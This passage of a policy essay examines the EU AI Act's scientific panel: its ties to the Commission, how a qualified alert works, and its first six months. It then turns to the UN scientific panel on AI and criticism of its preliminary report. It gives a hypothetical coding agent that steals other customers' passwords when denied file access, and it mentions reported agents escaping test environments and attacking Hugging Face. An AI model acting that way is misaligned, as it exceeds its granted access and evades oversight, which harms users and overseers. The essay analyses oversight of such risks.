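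Four of the code's 13 authors, including Bengio, now sit on the panel. They know what the code was meant to achieve, though they may be slow to see its faults. The panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

The panel still depends on the European Commission in several ways. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the Commission the final decision on the chair and has the AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the secretariat. The panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its own rules of procedure. The Commission can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or secrecy. The regulation gives it no right to dismiss them for their opinions, but it can decline to renew their terms.

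The pay rules also favour the Commission's priorities. Members may start work on a warning about a dangerous model at any time, but the regulation provides payment only for tasks that the AI Office requests.

### What a qualified alert can do

Panel members can issue a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level". They do not have to prove that the model has hurt anyone. They can also use an alert to argue that a model belongs in the Act's strictest category, for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. An alert must give a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the reasons for concern, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

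Suppose a panel member discovers that a popular coding agent, when it lacks permission to open a file, sometimes steals another customer's password. The company says it has fixed the fault but will not show its tests. The case could then go through these steps:

1. The secretariat appoints a rapporteur, the member who leads the work. With the support of at least 20 of the 60 members, the rapporteur asks the AI Office to obtain the test results. The request has to explain why the work is impossible without them.
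2. The AI Office has two weeks to decide. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. If it agrees, the Commission sends the company a request.
3. The rapporteur and two other members read the results through a secure system. They find that the agent still steals passwords in 3% of tests.
4. At least 31 members vote for an alert, and the panel sends it to the AI Office.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to choose a response. It can demand more information, evaluate the model, or ask the company to reduce the risk. In a serious case it can seek to have the model restricted or withdrawn. It first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states.
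6. If the AI Office goes ahead, the secretariat picks three panel members to advise on the measures. A company that does not comply can face a fine.

Members could skip the first three steps if the published evidence were strong enough. If they needed the company's documents, only the rapporteur and two colleagues would get access. The other members would have to vote based on those three people's judgement, much as the public relies on METR's judgement when a company has cut evidence from a report.

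The voting rule could also block alerts. An alert needs a majority of all members, so an expert who is travelling or too busy to read the file counts against it. Schuett and colleagues saw the same danger in high quorums. The regulation lets the panel adopt a "silence procedure", under which members who do not reply usually count as agreeing. This could solve the problem if the panel uses it for alerts.

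The panel can set the AI Office's agenda but cannot bind it. The Office can close an alert without taking action, and the regulation requires it to explain a refusal to obtain documents but not a decision to close an alert. It can also ask for more information, and the two weeks do not start until the alert is complete. Members may be able to publish their reasons, since the regulation calls for publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. In a dispute about unpublished safety tests, these exceptions could cover most of the important details.

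A company with inadequate safeguards can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). None of the other outside experts in the cases so far could start a process that might lead to a fine this large.

### The panel's first six months

The panel is not known to have issued a qualified alert by early December 2026. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission received its full powers to enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission intended to rely on the panel's alerts during that year. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could have issued an alert for the first ten months.

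The AI Act scientific panel has had some influence on what the Commission asks AI companies. In late August 2026, the AI Office sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about AI agents that had escaped from tests, including the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Members then contributed questions to new requests for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked the companies to report every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026).

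These were sensible questions, and companies must answer them. The panel may well have achieved more this way than with an alert, because the AI Office was already willing to act. An alert would matter more if the office were reluctant. However, outsiders do not know which questions came from members, and the companies' answers are not public.

Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. The panel is likely to have the same difficulty, because its members can examine a model that anyone can buy but have little chance of noticing something that goes wrong inside a laboratory. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Bertuzzi, 2026) also reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are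 Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts are asking how far the regulators' powers extend. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life. If that is wrong, an alert about an unreleased model could fail on legal grounds, however good the evidence.

The AI Office also has limited capacity. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in the spring of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The 60 panel members add expertise, but nearly all have other jobs, and Office staff must process whatever they send.

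### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The secretary-general recommended 40 of more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, appointed them in February 2026. No country may have more than two members. The members, who serve in a personal capacity, elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

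Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, writes that developing countries wanted a modest role in guiding the panel and more say over nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. The governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they left the panel to write its own.

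The panel summarises existing research, including disagreements among scientists. It has no power to demand documents or recommend particular policies. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, only four months after its first meeting. The panel warned that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that institutions for independent assessment of AI are still "embryonic". It also pointed out that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. For those governments, the report could be the main alternative to relying on companies' own claims.

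A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the report in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They noted that the report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions, and that it contained no declarations of individual members' interests. They stressed that none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed creating the panel.

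Their other main complaint was that the report played down disagreement. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says in its disclaimer that it reflects a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. It also describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". Readers cannot tell which points were disputed, or by how many members. Forty experts from so many countries and disciplines must have disagreed about something important, and the panel's mandate required them to document it. New York's task force had at least reported that "some members" wanted stronger powers.

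Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel warned about companies assessing their own models, then relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This is a fair point about presentation, since the panel could have explained how it allowed for the bias. It is less clear what other evidence the panel could have used, because a body that summarises existing research cannot run its own tests.

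The critics were less persuasive on government influence. They thought it unclear whether states could filter the panel's findings, as governments do when they approve the summaries of UN climate reports line by line. But the AI panel's disclaimer states that the panel had full discretion over the content, and the United Nations' *FAQ* says the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The secretariat arrangement is less reassuring. Oweke writes that governments had not wanted to leave the secretariat to the UN's technology office, but that office now coordinates it.

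Neither the panel nor the UN is known to have replied directly to the criticism. When the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack on 21 September, the UN repeated that the secretariat did not direct the panel's scientific work (United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)). The UN also emphasised that the brief separated what the incident showed from what might happen in future. Its announcement did not mention any disagreement among members.

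A member who disagrees could still say so publicly, as Metzinger did. Coeckelbergh, who joined him in criticising the Commission in 2020, is now on the UN panel. The panel has another chance to publish its disagreements in its first full report, due in 2027. Publishing declarations of interest should be easier, since UN members already have to disclose their interests and Bengio, who sits on both panels, has a public declaration on the Commission's website.
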